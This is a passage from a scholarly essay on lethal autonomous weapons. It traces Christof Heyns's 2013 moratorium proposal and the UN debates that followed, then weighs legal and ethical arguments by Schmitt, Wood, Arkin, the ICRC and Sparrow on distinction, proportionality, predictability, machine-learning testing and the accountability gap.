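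Heyns thought the United States had already shown that restraint was possible. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, required that autonomous weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force". It barred the development and fielding of some types unless they went through special procedures and senior officials approved them. Heyns praised this as an important initiative and "a form of moratorium".

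Heyns was generous in describing the Pentagon's directive as a moratorium. Under his own proposal, a state would wait for an international framework, whereas the Pentagon could approve a weapon whenever its own officials were satisfied. The US delegate called the directive a "prudent, flexible, and responsible framework for the development and use" of autonomous capabilities, which sounds much more like a licensing system. Heyns's praise makes more sense as diplomacy, since he hoped an example from a leading military power would help win support for moratoria elsewhere.

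### Whether the weapons would make war easier

Much of Heyns's report concerned how autonomous weapons would behave in battle and who would answer for their mistakes. He also worried that even weapons that worked as intended would make governments more willing to go to war. People are reluctant to go to war, he argued, because they do not want to die, lose people they love or kill. Sending machines would weaken that reluctance. The public might lose interest in the fighting and leave officials to treat the decision as a financial or diplomatic question, until armed conflict came to seem normal.

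Heyns questioned the usual defence of unmanned weapons, which is that they lead to fewer deaths than ground troops would. He said this may be a false choice, because if the public would not support an invasion, the real alternative to sending machines may be to use no force at all. He added that total deaths could rise even if each conflict killed fewer people. For example, if the weapons halved the deaths in each conflict but made conflicts three times as common, total deaths would rise by 50%. He had no estimate of either effect, so the example shows only that a lower death toll per conflict does not prove the weapons would save lives overall.

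Heyns acknowledged critics' objection that precision bombs, high-altitude air strikes and drones also reduce casualties among the forces that use them, and so also remove a political restraint on war. Taken to its conclusion, the argument would rule out developing anything that makes war less brutal. Heyns answered that removing the risk to soldiers is different in kind from lowering it. He doubted that "war" was still the right word when one side faces no danger and bears only an economic cost, and called this "one-sided killing". He wrote that autonomous weapons take the problems of drones and air strikes "to their factual and legal extreme".

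This reply is not fully convincing, because it applies equally to armed drones. A drone pilot may sit thousands of miles from the target and face no more danger than the commander of an autonomous weapon. If the absence of risk turns war into one-sided killing, drones already do this, yet Heyns did not ask for a moratorium on them. In another report that September, he wrote that there was broad agreement that drones were not illegal weapons in themselves, and he concentrated on the rules for their use.

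Autonomy might well make force easier to use, but other parts of Heyns's report explain why better than his reply does. Remotely piloted aircraft need operators and a communications link, which limit how many a state can use and where. Autonomous weapons would loosen those limits, so a government could use force more often and in more places with the same number of people. They would also spare soldiers from deciding to kill a particular person, and Heyns counted reluctance to kill among the restraints on war.

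He also warned that war might not be riskless for the side using these weapons, because an enemy that finds no soldiers to attack may attack that side's civilians instead. Such reprisals would probably end the public's indifference before long, but they are a poor substitute for the restraint he feared would be lost.

### Targeted killing and policing

Heyns expected states to use autonomous weapons for targeted killing, the deliberate killing of chosen individuals, often far from any recognised battlefield. He based this on how states had used drones. The handbook chapter reproduces Alston's figure of more than 120 reported CIA drone strikes between 2002 and 2010, which outsiders could not verify. A weapon that could operate where communications fail would extend the reach of such programmes. Such a weapon would not always be clearly autonomous. If officials send it to find one named person,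 humans have chosen the target, but software still has to decide whether a man in the street is that person.

His concern about policing relies less on guesses about future wars. Outside armed conflict, human rights law governs the use of force, and it is stricter than the laws of war. Force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, as Human Rights Watch (2024) summarised in a submission to the UN Secretary-General. A soldier may attack an enemy combatant who poses no immediate threat, but a police officer may not shoot a suspect merely for belonging to a hostile group. A weapon that attacks whatever matches a description is therefore much further from meeting the standard for police than the standard for soldiers.

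Heyns feared that governments would use the weapons to suppress demonstrations, fight "wars" on drugs and terrorise their own people. He repeated another writer's remark that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups. This might appeal to a ruler, but soldiers' refusal to fire has sometimes been a crowd's last protection. Human Rights Watch has since added that such weapons would have difficulty telling peaceful protesters from violent ones.

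### Spread and hacking

Heyns thought the first countries to own autonomous weapons would not keep their advantage for long. They would sell or transfer some, and other states would build their own, with varying regard for the law. Armed groups and criminal cartels might also get them. He warned that outsiders could hack the weapons or "spoof" them by feeding false signals to their sensors.

Of these dangers, hacking is the least specific to autonomous weapons. Remotely piloted drones depend on a radio link that an enemy can jam or perhaps take over. Heyns listed the ability to work without such a link among states' reasons for wanting autonomous weapons. An autonomous weapon may therefore be harder to hijack in flight, but if someone corrupts its software, there may be no operator watching who could notice and stop it.

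The fear of proliferation can be used to argue for or against the moratorium. Fewer producers would mean fewer weapons to sell, copy or steal. But a state that expects its rivals to acquire the weapons anyway has a reason not to stop alone, and the national moratoria Heyns proposed did not depend on one another.

### The Council debate of 30 May 2013

About two dozen states commented on autonomous weapons when Heyns presented his report. Wareham, who coordinated the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, said this was the first time governments had given their views on the subject in a multilateral forum. According to Common Dreams (2013), Heyns told them that human rights required people to keep some form of "meaningful control" over weapons.

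Nobody objected to further discussion, but few governments endorsed the moratorium. Sierra Leone and Cuba backed it explicitly. Pakistan wanted a ban on use, not just national moratoria, and cited the treaty against blinding lasers as a precedent. It argued that developing countries had suffered most from recent wars and would suffer most from the new weapons. Britain considered existing law sufficient and said it had no plans to support an international ban. Article 36 reported this as a rejection of both a ban and the moratorium, although the British delegate had mentioned only a ban.

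The other large military powers were more guarded. China thought the discussion was at a very early stage and the subject needed more study. Russia said such machines could significantly undermine the international legal system's ability to maintain minimal order. France said it did not have or intend to acquire robotic weapons that could fire independently, and it wanted humans to keep the decision to open fire.

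This pattern fits Anderson and Waxman's prediction fairly well. None of the states that Heyns had named as developing or using highly automated weapons supported the moratorium. Israel and South Korea, which had made two of the weapons on his list, did not speak about the subject.

Governments disagreed more openly about where to hold the discussion. Brazil and Switzerland supported an expert panel. Austria found the idea interesting but did not think the Human Rights Council was the right place for it, and France questioned whether the panel was necessary. France and Brazil suggested the CCW as a forum. The United States wanted a body that focused on the laws of war and included states that had lethal autonomous weapons or were considering them.

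That preference prevailed. The Council never issued the call for moratoria, and the High Commissioner for Human Rights never convened the panel. By the end of 2013, the CCW's member states had agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014. Moving the discussion to the CCW brought in military and technical experts whom the Council lacked. It also gave each sceptical government a veto, whereas the Council can pass resolutions by majority vote, though they are not binding.

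### From a pause to a prohibition

Heyns welcomed the CCW talks in his next annual report as "an important and serious step forward". The extract in Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report of the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2014) contains only one recommendation on autonomous weapons, which is that the Human Rights Council stay engaged and make its voice heard. He did not renew the call for a moratorium in the extract. His main concern was that disarmament officials and human rights officials would each deal with half of the problem.

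By 2016 Heyns had moved from calling for a pause to calling for a ban. Kiai and Heyns (2016), in *Joint report of the Special Rapporteur on the Rights to Freedom*, gave advice on managing demonstrations. *UN rapporteurs call for ban*, by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reported that Heyns and Maina Kiai, who held the UN post on freedom of assembly, recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons "that require no meaningful human control". The two experts also wrote that police officers must always remain personally in control of the release of force.

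This proposal was narrower than the 2013 moratorium in one way, because it applied only to weapons without meaningful human control. It left open how much control would be enough. But it had no time limit. Later that year Heyns told the General Assembly that he still wanted the Council involved because other UN bodies could deal with weapons in war, but none played the same role in domestic policing. If the Council ignored the matter, he said, there would be "a clear protection gap".

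Heyns then joined the Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts, separate from the Council, that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee was rewriting its guidance on Article 6 of the Covenant, which protects the right to life. According to UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Continues to Discuss Draft General Comment* (2018), it adopted a draft paragraph on new weapons that spring. It approved the whole text in the autumn, and the UN published it as the Committee's *General comment no. 36* (2019).

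The UN Human Rights Committee wrote that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgement" raise difficult legal and ethical questions. It said states should not develop them and put them into operation, in war or in peace, unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. This standard keeps Heyns's burden of proof but does not require states to wait for an international framework. The Committee also mentioned development, which Heyns had left out in 2013, although "developed and put into operation" could prohibit each step separately or only the two together. The Committee did not say who must establish that a weapon conforms. If each state may decide for itself, the standard adds little to the weapons reviews that many governments already had to carry out.

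A less conspicuous passage may require more of states. The Committee wrote that they should "in general" disclose their criteria for attacking people or objects with lethal force. An earlier draft qualified this with "subject to compelling security considerations", and the rapporteur for the text suggested "where possible" instead. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3553rd meeting* (2018) shows that one member, Politi, objected that the looser phrase would leave out autonomous weapons controlled by artificial intelligence. The criteria for such a weapon would presumably include its target signature, which armies have good reason to keep secret because an enemy who knew it could learn to avoid or imitate it.

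General comments interpret the Covenant but do not bind states as the treaty itself does. Critics of autonomous weapons could still cite the Committee's text as a human rights standard while the CCW talks continued. In its 2024 submission, Human Rights Watch still called Heyns's 2013 report "seminal". Human Rights Watch (2024) also reported that in August 2024 Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for a treaty by 2026 to prohibit weapons that function without human control or oversight and cannot comply with the laws of war.

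## Following the laws of war and foreseeing the attack

Heyns and the lawyers who defended autonomous weapons agreed in 2013 that an army may not use one where the weapon cannot distinguish lawful targets from the civilians around them. They disagreed about how often that would happen. That depends partly on what sensors and software can recognise, and partly on whether the person who activates the weapon can foresee what it will do, since a commander has to judge an attack before it happens.

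### Telling fighters from civilians

Heyns said, for example, that a machine might well fail to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a combatant in plain clothes. Neither wears a uniform, so the weapon has to identify them by what they carry and how they behave. A farmer carrying a length of pipe and a fighter carrying a rocket launcher may look alike from above. A soldier on the spot might notice a half-dug irrigation ditch and realise what the pipe is for.

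Heyns named three obstacles: sensors were not good enough, robots could not understand context, and programmers would struggle to turn the law's language about protected people into code. He expected the most trouble in civil wars and counter-insurgency, where fighters can often be identified only by what they do. Wood (2025) defends autonomous weapons in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* but concedes that an observer may not be able to tell when civilians have lost their protection by keeping lookout, directing mortar fire by mobile phone or carrying supplies to combat units.

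Wood proposes programming the weapon cautiously. The law already requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. The weapon could therefore attack only people it detects using arms against its own side or civilians. It would not attack the lookouts and suppliers, but Wood argues that it would rarely attack anyone the law protects.

This answers much of Heyns's worry, but it means letting many lawful targets go. Even a man firing a gun is not always a fighter. In its *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), formed to promote a ban, describes a man firing a rifle who looks hostile until somebody glances around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. ICRAC used the story to show how people go wrong when they think too quickly, so it counts against hasty soldiers too. But an officer can train soldiers to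 take that second look, whereas software that checks for a rifle and a muzzle flash will not search for a wolf unless somebody thought of that possibility beforehand.

Recognising surrender may be easier for a machine than some critics assumed when they argued that a robot would have to read a soldier's intentions. Wood replies that Additional Protocol I protects a combatant who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the attacker only has to recognise the signal. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or show a white flag. Aircraft waggle their wings, and ships lower their flags. Software can learn to recognise signals like these.

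Wounded soldiers are a harder case because those who keep fighting remain lawful targets, so the weapon would have to determine whether someone can still defend himself. Wood points out that attackers are judged under the law by the information reasonably available to them. An infantryman clearing a trench can hear screams and look before firing. The pilot of a fast jet can do neither, but nobody concludes that air attacks on trenches are illegal. Wood would judge an autonomous weapon in the same way, according to its distance from the fighting and the quality of its sensors.

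The comparison with the pilot is fair for a weapon that attacks from high up. It is less fair for a small ground robot that takes an infantryman's place but has a cheap camera. If poor sensors lower the standard, an army could reduce its duties to the wounded by buying worse equipment. The rules on proportionality and on choosing the less harmful weapon do little to prevent this, because they deal with harm to civilians, while a wounded enemy soldier depends mainly on a person or machine recognising the wound.

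### What machines can recognise

Wood wrote in December 2025 that machines could already match clothing to an enemy uniform, and that existing autonomous platforms could recognise some gestures of surrender. He cited works from 2016 and 2020 for the claim about uniforms. He gave no error rates for either task, and without them nobody can compare a machine with a soldier or decide where it would be lawful to use the machine.

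In one of his hypothetical examples, a less capable drone recognises combat dress with high reliability but weapons with only medium reliability, so it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Heyns had worried about a civilian with a piece of metal 12 years earlier, and a defender of the technology still thought much the same fault was realistic.

Objects are usually easier to identify as targets than people, and few other things look like a tank. But weapons can still mistake civilian objects for military ones. Some anti-tank weapons identify targets by a particular sound or ground vibration, and Wood accepts that these may attack heavy construction or farm machinery, just as a missile that homes in on radars may attack a civilian one. The ICRC added in 2018 that an object's status can change over time. A lorry may carry shells in the morning and flour in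 the afternoon, with the same shape and engine noise.

The problem is worse because real targets are rare. In an invented example, a recogniser detects 95% of military trucks and wrongly flags only 1% of civilian ones. A weapon using it searches an area with 10 military and 990 civilian trucks.

| | Trucks in the area | Share flagged | Expected number flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 10 | 95% | 9.5 |
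| Civilian | 990 | 1% | 9.9 |

Just over half the trucks the recogniser flags are civilian, so if the weapon destroyed the first truck it flagged, it would be slightly more likely to hit a civilian truck than a military one. On a road with 500 military and 500 civilian trucks, the same recogniser would flag about 475 military trucks and 5 civilian ones. A single accuracy figure is therefore very little help in judging whether a weapon can distinguish lawful targets in practice. A commander also needs to know how many civilians are in the area, and that number can change after launch.

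### Weighing civilian harm during a battle

Proportionality requires a different kind of judgement, partly because, as Heyns stressed, the value of a target changes from moment to moment. Michael Schmitt, a professor at the US Naval War College writing in a personal capacity, gave an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013). Attacking a command post brings a large military advantage early in a war, but much less once the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. If the attack is likely to kill five civilians, those deaths may be excessive late in the war even if they would not have been earlier.

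Estimating civilian harm is the easier part of judging whether an attack is proportionate. Armed forces already have a procedure for this, based on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings, and the likelihood that civilians are inside. Schmitt thought a machine could usually make the estimate about as reliably as they do. But the procedure only determines how senior an officer must approve the attack. That officer then judges proportionality by weighing the expected harm against the military advantage, and Schmitt conceded that machines were unlikely to make robust assessments of military advantage in the near future.

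He proposed that people make most of the judgement in advance. Before launch, officers would set a very conservative limit on civilian harm for each kind of target, such as a tank. The software could then adjust the limit within rules that people had written. It might raise the limit for a tank that is part of a large concentration, and change it depending on whether the tank is heading towards or away from the front.

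This is close to an arrangement that Heyns reported other experts as favouring, in which commanders judge proportionality, at least at first, and leave other tasks to the machine. It works as long as the battle develops as the officers anticipated. The weapon's sensors can detect which way a tank is driving, but not that the enemy's generals have just asked for a ceasefire. Somebody would have to send the weapon a new limit or call it back. If the communications link is down, it will continue to apply the commanders' original judgement even though circumstances have changed.

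Schmitt would answer that the law requires attackers to be reasonable, not perfect, and that people also misjudge unexpected events under pressure. Heyns agreed that humans sometimes attack because they have misunderstood a situation. But he noted that lawyers explain proportionality with phrases such as "common sense" and "good faith", and he left open whether anyone could ever program a machine to apply them.

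### The ethical governor

The roboticist Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology took up the programming problem directly. With colleagues, he designed and simulated an "ethical governor", a piece of software placed between the part of a robot that proposes an attack and the parts that would carry it out. It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine from running too fast. Before each attack the prototype carries out four checks:

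1. It checks whether the sensors have identified the target with enough certainty. People set the threshold before the mission.
2. It compares the proposed attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war, such as a ban on attacks close to a cultural landmark. A single violation blocks the attack.
3. It checks whether the orders for this mission require an attack. If they do not, the robot holds its fire.
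4. It compares the available weapons and firing positions and looks for the combination that would stop the target with the least damage to its surroundings. If every option does too much harm for the importance of the target, the robot does not fire.

The robot therefore fires only if several conditions are all met. This is a sound way to design a dangerous machine, but it depends on the governor receiving accurate information. The governor's designers assumed that sensors would eventually distinguish combatants from civilians despite the confusion of battle. If the recognition software labels the farmer's pipe a rocket launcher, with a certainty above the threshold, the governor can apply every rule correctly and the robot will still kill the farmer. The fourth check also needs a figure for the target's importance, so it has the same problem as Schmitt's preset limits.

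Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, called the remaining problems "daunting" and included this kind of recognition among them. He thought soldiers' record was poor and was convinced that robots could behave better, though he did not expect them to behave perfectly.

His main evidence was a 2006 report by the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines who had served in Iraq. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% of the two groups combined thought all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Very angry troops were about twice as likely to behave unethically.

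These figures support Arkin's claim that emotion contributes to abuse, and a robot has no anger to act on. They are weaker evidence that robots would kill fewer civilians. The survey measured kicks, property damage and attitudes, and an army would not use an autonomous weapon for tasks such as house searches, where this kind of mistreatment can occur. It also did not measure how often troops mistook a civilian for a fighter, the error that critics of the weapons fear most. Soldiers' bad conduct leaves room for improvement, but it does not show that autonomous weapons would do better.

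### Robots that can hold their fire

Arkin makes a stronger argument about fear. A soldier who cannot tell whether an approaching stranger is armed may shoot first to survive. A robot does not need to protect itself, so its commander can let it take the risk. Heyns found this persuasive and wrote that a robot might move closer to an unknown person and return fire only when fired upon. He thought a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might well comply with the law.

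Arkin's argument applies to only some weapons. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, so it cannot wait for an enemy to shoot first and then return fire. Armies would also have to accept losing expensive machines to people who turned out to be hostile, and a commander with few robots may be less willing to let them hold fire than Arkin hoped.

A more basic objection is that the operator of a remotely controlled robot is also in no danger and can also wait. The benefit comes from keeping people out of range, and an army can do that without letting software choose the target. The ICRC made this point about the related argument that autonomous weapons protect the soldiers of the side using them. It accepted an exception for missile defence and similar tasks, where people cannot react fast enough.

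Arkin also expected autonomous systems to combine information from many sensors faster than a person can, and to avoid distorting new facts to fit an existing belief, as he and others thought the crew of the *Vincennes* had done. These advantages are real in principle, but software can also present the same information to a human operator. When there are minutes to spare, an operator using the software may make a better decision than either would alone.

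### Schmitt's legal defence

Human Rights Watch based its 2012 call for a ban partly on the claim that fully autonomous weapons could not meet legal standards. Schmitt replied that the organisation had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether it is used unlawfully. Biological weapons are unlawful even when an army aims them at enemy soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that can be used unlawfully, as when someone shoots a civilian.

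A weapon is unlawful in itself on grounds of distinction only if an army using it as intended could never aim it at a lawful target. Iraq's Scud missiles in the 1991 Gulf War were too inaccurate to fire lawfully at cities, but Iraq could have fired them lawfully at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was not illegal. Schmitt used the same reasoning to argue that even an autonomous weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers at all might lawfully attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or ships far from any sea lane, provided something kept it from straying into places where civilians live.

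Schmitt accepted, however, that a weapon designed to attack people in cities is unlawful in itself if it cannot distinguish fighters from civilians. He also thought that an army could not use an autonomous weapon on its own if the army could feasibly improve identification, for instance by sending a surveillance drone ahead. His argument therefore defends autonomous weapons as a category, but the ones that most worry critics would still need an ability that nobody had demonstrated in 2013.

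Schmitt also objected that critics held machines to a higher standard than people. Pilots routinely attack aircraft beyond visual range, where they cannot read anyone's intentions. In 1994 the pilots of two American F-15s flew close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in northern Iraq to identify them by sight, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down. As for compassion, he wrote that emotions had restrained soldiers in some wars but led to terrible suffering in others, including those in Rwanda and the Balkans.

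These are good arguments against the claim that autonomous weapons can never comply with the law. They are weaker against Heyns, who did not make that claim and asked whether states could permit the weapons in some situations and prohibit them in others. He and Schmitt largely agreed on the law and differed mostly on what to do while the facts were uncertain. Schmitt feared that an early ban would rule out weapons that might reduce harm to civilians.

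Legal scholars still disagree about whether autonomous weapons can comply with the laws of war. In *Beyond the Ban*, Trabucco and Heller divide them into "techno-pessimists", who insist that the weapons will never be able to comply, and "techno-optimists", who think they eventually will and could make war less violent. In *The Fetishization of "The Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller answers critics who accused him of being too optimistic about the technology.

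### A duty to use the more precise weapon

The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions when choosing weapons, which could oblige them to use autonomous weapons if these spare more civilians. Heyns compared this possible duty to the view of some human rights groups that armies should use "smart" bombs where they have them.

Wood develops the point with a hypothetical attack on an enemy command centre in a city. The building usually holds five to ten civilians, such as cleaners and secretaries, and he supposes that the military advantage would justify up to 20 civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone inside and might damage the offices next door. The small armed drone that confuses mops with rifles would kill all the soldiers and three to five civilians, roughly half as many civilians as the bomb. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and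 must not use the bomb if both weapons are available.

The bomb kills a cleaner because she is close to a target, whereas the drone shoots her because it has classified her as one. To many readers, the drone's shot will look like an attack on a civilian, which no military advantage can justify. Wood answers that only people can break the law, and that the officer aims both weapons at the same command centre, knowing that each will kill some civilians but wishing to kill none. A bomb cannot distinguish civilians from combatants at all, so it would be strange to condemn the drone for doing so imperfectly.

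Wood's argument is hard to resist given the numbers in the example, but it depends mostly on them. The officer knows how many civilians are inside and how often the drone makes mistakes, and the drone stays in the building. Nobody could make the same comparison for a poorly tested weapon in a busy street. The example also leaves out a third weapon, the same small drone with an operator who looks at the picture before each shot. The operator would probably recognise a mop, so the duty to spare civilians would favour this drone over both the bomb and the autonomous version if the army has one and its radio works.

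Whether autonomous weapons would save civilians therefore depends on the alternative and on how armies use them. The ICRC noted that supporters of armed drones had made a similar claim about precision. Accurate guidance does not help people if the information about the target is wrong or if an army defines its targets too broadly. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* (2019) states that precision technologies "are not beneficial in themselves" and that the consequences depend on how armies use them in practice.

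### Who has to judge the attack

The ICRC's main reply to Arkin applies however good his governor might become. Since the laws of war bind people, not machines, the user must be able to judge whether an attack will be lawful. The ICRC argued that a commander who is uncertain about the time, place and target may be unable to make that judgement. The ICRC (2022) later proposed limits on duration, area and scale so that people could exercise judgement "in relation to a specific attack".

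Wood starts from the same premise but reaches the opposite conclusion, that the officer has judged the attack once the drone leaves for the command centre. He argues that a machine cannot act and therefore cannot attack anyone, so everything after the drone leaves is a process, like the flight of a shell. The ICRC, by contrast, describes an autonomous weapon as starting an attack itself when it meets a matching target, and wants the user's judgement to cover that attack.

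So the two sides disagree about what counts as one attack. Wood's view makes sense when the drone spends 20 minutes in one building. It is harder to accept if an officer sends a hundred drones to search a province for a week, because a single decision would have to cover strikes on people and places the officer has never heard of. Wood accepts that a weapon without limits on time and area could endanger large areas. But he would address this by asking whether the officer took enough care, whereas the ICRC wants limits that make the judgement possible.

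The ICRC's argument does not rule out relying on a governor, since officers already rely on guidance systems whose code they have never read. But to rely on a governor responsibly, an officer must know fairly well how the weapon will behave in the place where it is used. Wood agrees that combatants must understand their weapons well enough to judge the risks. Both positions therefore depend on how well people can predict what an autonomous weapon will do.

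### Predictability and reliability

The ICRC defines predictability as knowledge of how a weapon will probably function in given circumstances and what effects will result. It defines reliability as knowledge of how consistently the weapon will function as intended, without failures or unintended effects. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019) more simply describes reliability as a measure of how often a system fails, and predictability as a measure of how it will perform in a particular circumstance.

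A weapon can be reliable without its effects being predictable. An anti-personnel mine that always explodes at ten kilograms of pressure is very reliable, but the soldier who lays it cannot predict whom it will kill. The ICRC distinguishes two senses of predictability. The mine is predictable in the narrow sense, because people know the process by which it carries out its task, but not in the broad sense, because they don't know what the outcome will be.

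In the broad sense every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable, because something in its surroundings triggers the attack. The ICRC traces the uncertainty to three sources:

- The design may contain software errors, or biases that the programmers did not notice.
- The environment may be cluttered and changeable. A populated area contains far more that could confuse a sensor than the deep sea does.
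- The weapon and the environment may interact badly, even if neither would cause trouble alone.

When a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, the cause was a bad interaction. The battery's criteria for identifying missiles were too broad, but they might have caused little harm if no friendly aircraft had been nearby. The ICRC mentions related "normal accidents", in which the system does not function as expected even though nobody can find a clear error. An enemy can also cause bad interactions deliberately by feeding false signals to the sensors.

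The ICRC acknowledges that human-controlled weapons are not fully predictable either. Wood concludes that the test should be whether a weapon is predictable enough for a particular mission, and that a less predictable weapon will have fewer lawful uses. This test is reasonable, but an officer can apply it only with a decent estimate of how often the weapon goes wrong, and machine learning makes such estimates harder to obtain.

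### Why machine learning is hard to test

Programmers write the rules of a conventional system, so a tester can read them and look for mistakes. In machine learning, a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples, such as labelled photographs of vehicles. The resulting system may work very well, but nobody has written down the rules it follows. The ICRC describes many such systems as black boxes, meaning that people can see the inputs and outputs but not how the system gets from one to the other. This makes them unpredictable even in the narrow sense.

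A recogniser may also have learned something its developers did not intend. If most of the tanks in its training photographs stood on muddy ground, it might have learned to recognise mud instead of tanks. It would then do well in tests on similar photographs and badly in a desert. The ICRC warned that image-recognition systems do not understand meaning or context and "make mistakes that a human never would". An experienced soldier's mistakes are more familiar, so officers know roughly when to expect them.

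Testers can only try examples and count errors, which takes many examples when errors are rare. In the truck example, the recogniser would have to flag no more than about 0.1% of civilian trucks for the expected number of wrongly flagged trucks to fall to one. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, testers would need to show it about 3,000 civilian trucks without a mistake. The result would hold only for trucks, weather and camera angles like those in the test, and an enemy has strong reason to create different conditions.

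The ICRC added that testing becomes harder as a system can do more things and as its inputs become more complex. Assessing risk requires both the probability of a bad outcome and its severity, so the ICRC concluded that without an estimate of the probability, nobody can say whether the risk to civilians is acceptable. Wood is right that a weapon need only be predictable enough, but the strongest answer to his test is that people may be unable to find out whether a weapon meets it.

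By 2019 the ICRC doubted that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments". Schmitt offered similar settings, remote deserts and empty seas, as proof that the weapons are not inherently illegal, but the ICRC treated such places as close to the limit of what the law allows.

### Weapons that keep learning after review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to review new weapons, but as a treaty rule it binds only states that have joined the protocol, and the United States has not. The review makes sense for most weapons because they stay the same. If a shell scatters fragments over a certain distance in tests, lawyers can assume that later shells of the same design will do much the same.

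Machine learning can happen in training, before an army deploys a weapon, or afterwards, while the weapon is carrying out its task. If a weapon keeps learning in the field, engineers might test it in March and lawyers approve it in April, but by June its software would respond differently to the same scene, and nobody would have tested that version. The ICRC found it "difficult to see" how a state could ever approve such a weapon, since its test results would not be valid for the future.

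The ICRC's objection that a weapon can change after its legal review is one of its firmest technical arguments, but also one of its narrowest. An army can avoid the problem by freezing the software before the review and switching off learning in the field. It can then retrain the weapon at home and review each new version. These reviews would slow the army down when an enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, so commanders will be tempted to treat a new version as a minor update that needs no review. Freezing the software also leaves the other problems unsolved, because people still can't see how the software produces its outputs.

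### Time in the air

A fully tested weapon can still have unexpected effects if it stays out long enough. The two-day loiter in the ICRC's example lasts 288 times as long as the ten-minute flight, but the risk to civilians does not necessarily grow in proportion. It may hardly grow over an empty stretch of sea, while in a town it might jump at eight in the morning, when the schools open.

The extra time matters because the scene can change after the officer has judged it. Before a ten-minute flight, an officer can expect most of a recent picture of the area to remain accurate. Over two days, the number of people on the streets will rise and fall, soldiers may leave the building where they were sleeping, and refugees may move in. A limit on civilian harm that was right for the first hour may be wrong by the second evening if the front has moved and the target no longer matters.

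Recognition errors also accumulate over time. In the earlier illustration, the weapon would flag, on average, 9.9 of the 990 civilian trucks in its area. If those trucks drove away and another 990 arrived, it would flag about 9.9 more on average, even with the same error rate.

### What perfect predictability would leave open

Better sensors, more testing and shorter missions could reduce many of these dangers, in some places perhaps enough to satisfy the law, but the ICRC thought ethical objections would remain. Even if a weapon attacked enemy combatants with complete predictability and never harmed a civilian, people could still object that no human had decided to kill those combatants and that the process denied them their dignity. The ICRC observed that few people would argue for developing autonomous nuclear weapons, even if engineers could ensure they were extremely predictable and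 reliable.

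## Who is responsible for a killing that no human chose

When a soldier shoots a civilian, investigators can ask what the soldier saw and intended. An autonomous weapon has no intentions, and the people who built and launched it may never have thought about the person it killed. Critics worry about an accountability gap, in which no one can fairly be held responsible for a wrongful killing.

In a hypothetical case, an army launches a loitering weapon to search a rural district for three hours and destroy enemy troop carriers. Its target signature describes a vehicle of a certain length, height and engine heat. A school bus fits the description, and the weapon destroys it, killing 20 children. Nobody in the army wanted to attack a bus or knew the weapon was about to.

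"Responsible" can mean several things here. Legal liability means that a court can punish someone for a crime, or make a person or company pay damages. Moral responsibility means that others can rightly blame people for what they did, or at least demand an explanation. State responsibility means that a country has broken international law and owes reparation, even if no individual is guilty. One kind of responsibility can exist without another. A government may pay the victims' families even though a court acquits the officer, and a minister may deserve blame for a decision that was not a crime.

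### Sparrow's argument

The best-known argument about the gap comes from the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagined an aircraft, directed by artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The machine has not made a mistake. It knows that they want to surrender and has its own reasons for killing them, such as the cost of guarding prisoners. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom to put on trial. His argument has these steps:

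1. An army fights justly only if someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes, especially the deaths of civilians.
2. Programmers cannot fairly answer for choices that they could neither control nor predict.
3. The commanding officer cannot fairly answer for them either, once the weapon really chooses its own targets.
4. The machine cannot answer for them because nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates.
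6. An army therefore may not use such weapons.

Sparrow defended the first premise as a minimal form of respect for an enemy. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and what the reasons were, and courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify a culprit. He accepted that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that "typically" make it impossible to find anyone responsible.

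Sparrow gave two reasons for excusing the programmers. If they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. And if the weapon learns from experience, its choices may depend more on what it has learned than on its original program. He compared blaming the programmers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

The commander is a more serious candidate, because armies already hold commanders responsible when artillery shells land off target. Sparrow accepted this comparison for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but not for weapons that make their own choices, because the commander's orders would influence those choices without determining them. He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are capable enough to act outside their commanders' control but not mature enough to be held responsible for what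 they do. An army could still blame the commander, but it would risk punishing someone for events they couldn't control. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unfair either to the people they might kill or to the commander.

Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that people might pity, and might regret if the machine turned out to be innocent. But people would then have to care about its destruction as they would about a soldier's death, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would achieve nothing. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls the whole argument the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection, because it leaves no programmer, commander or machine morally responsible.

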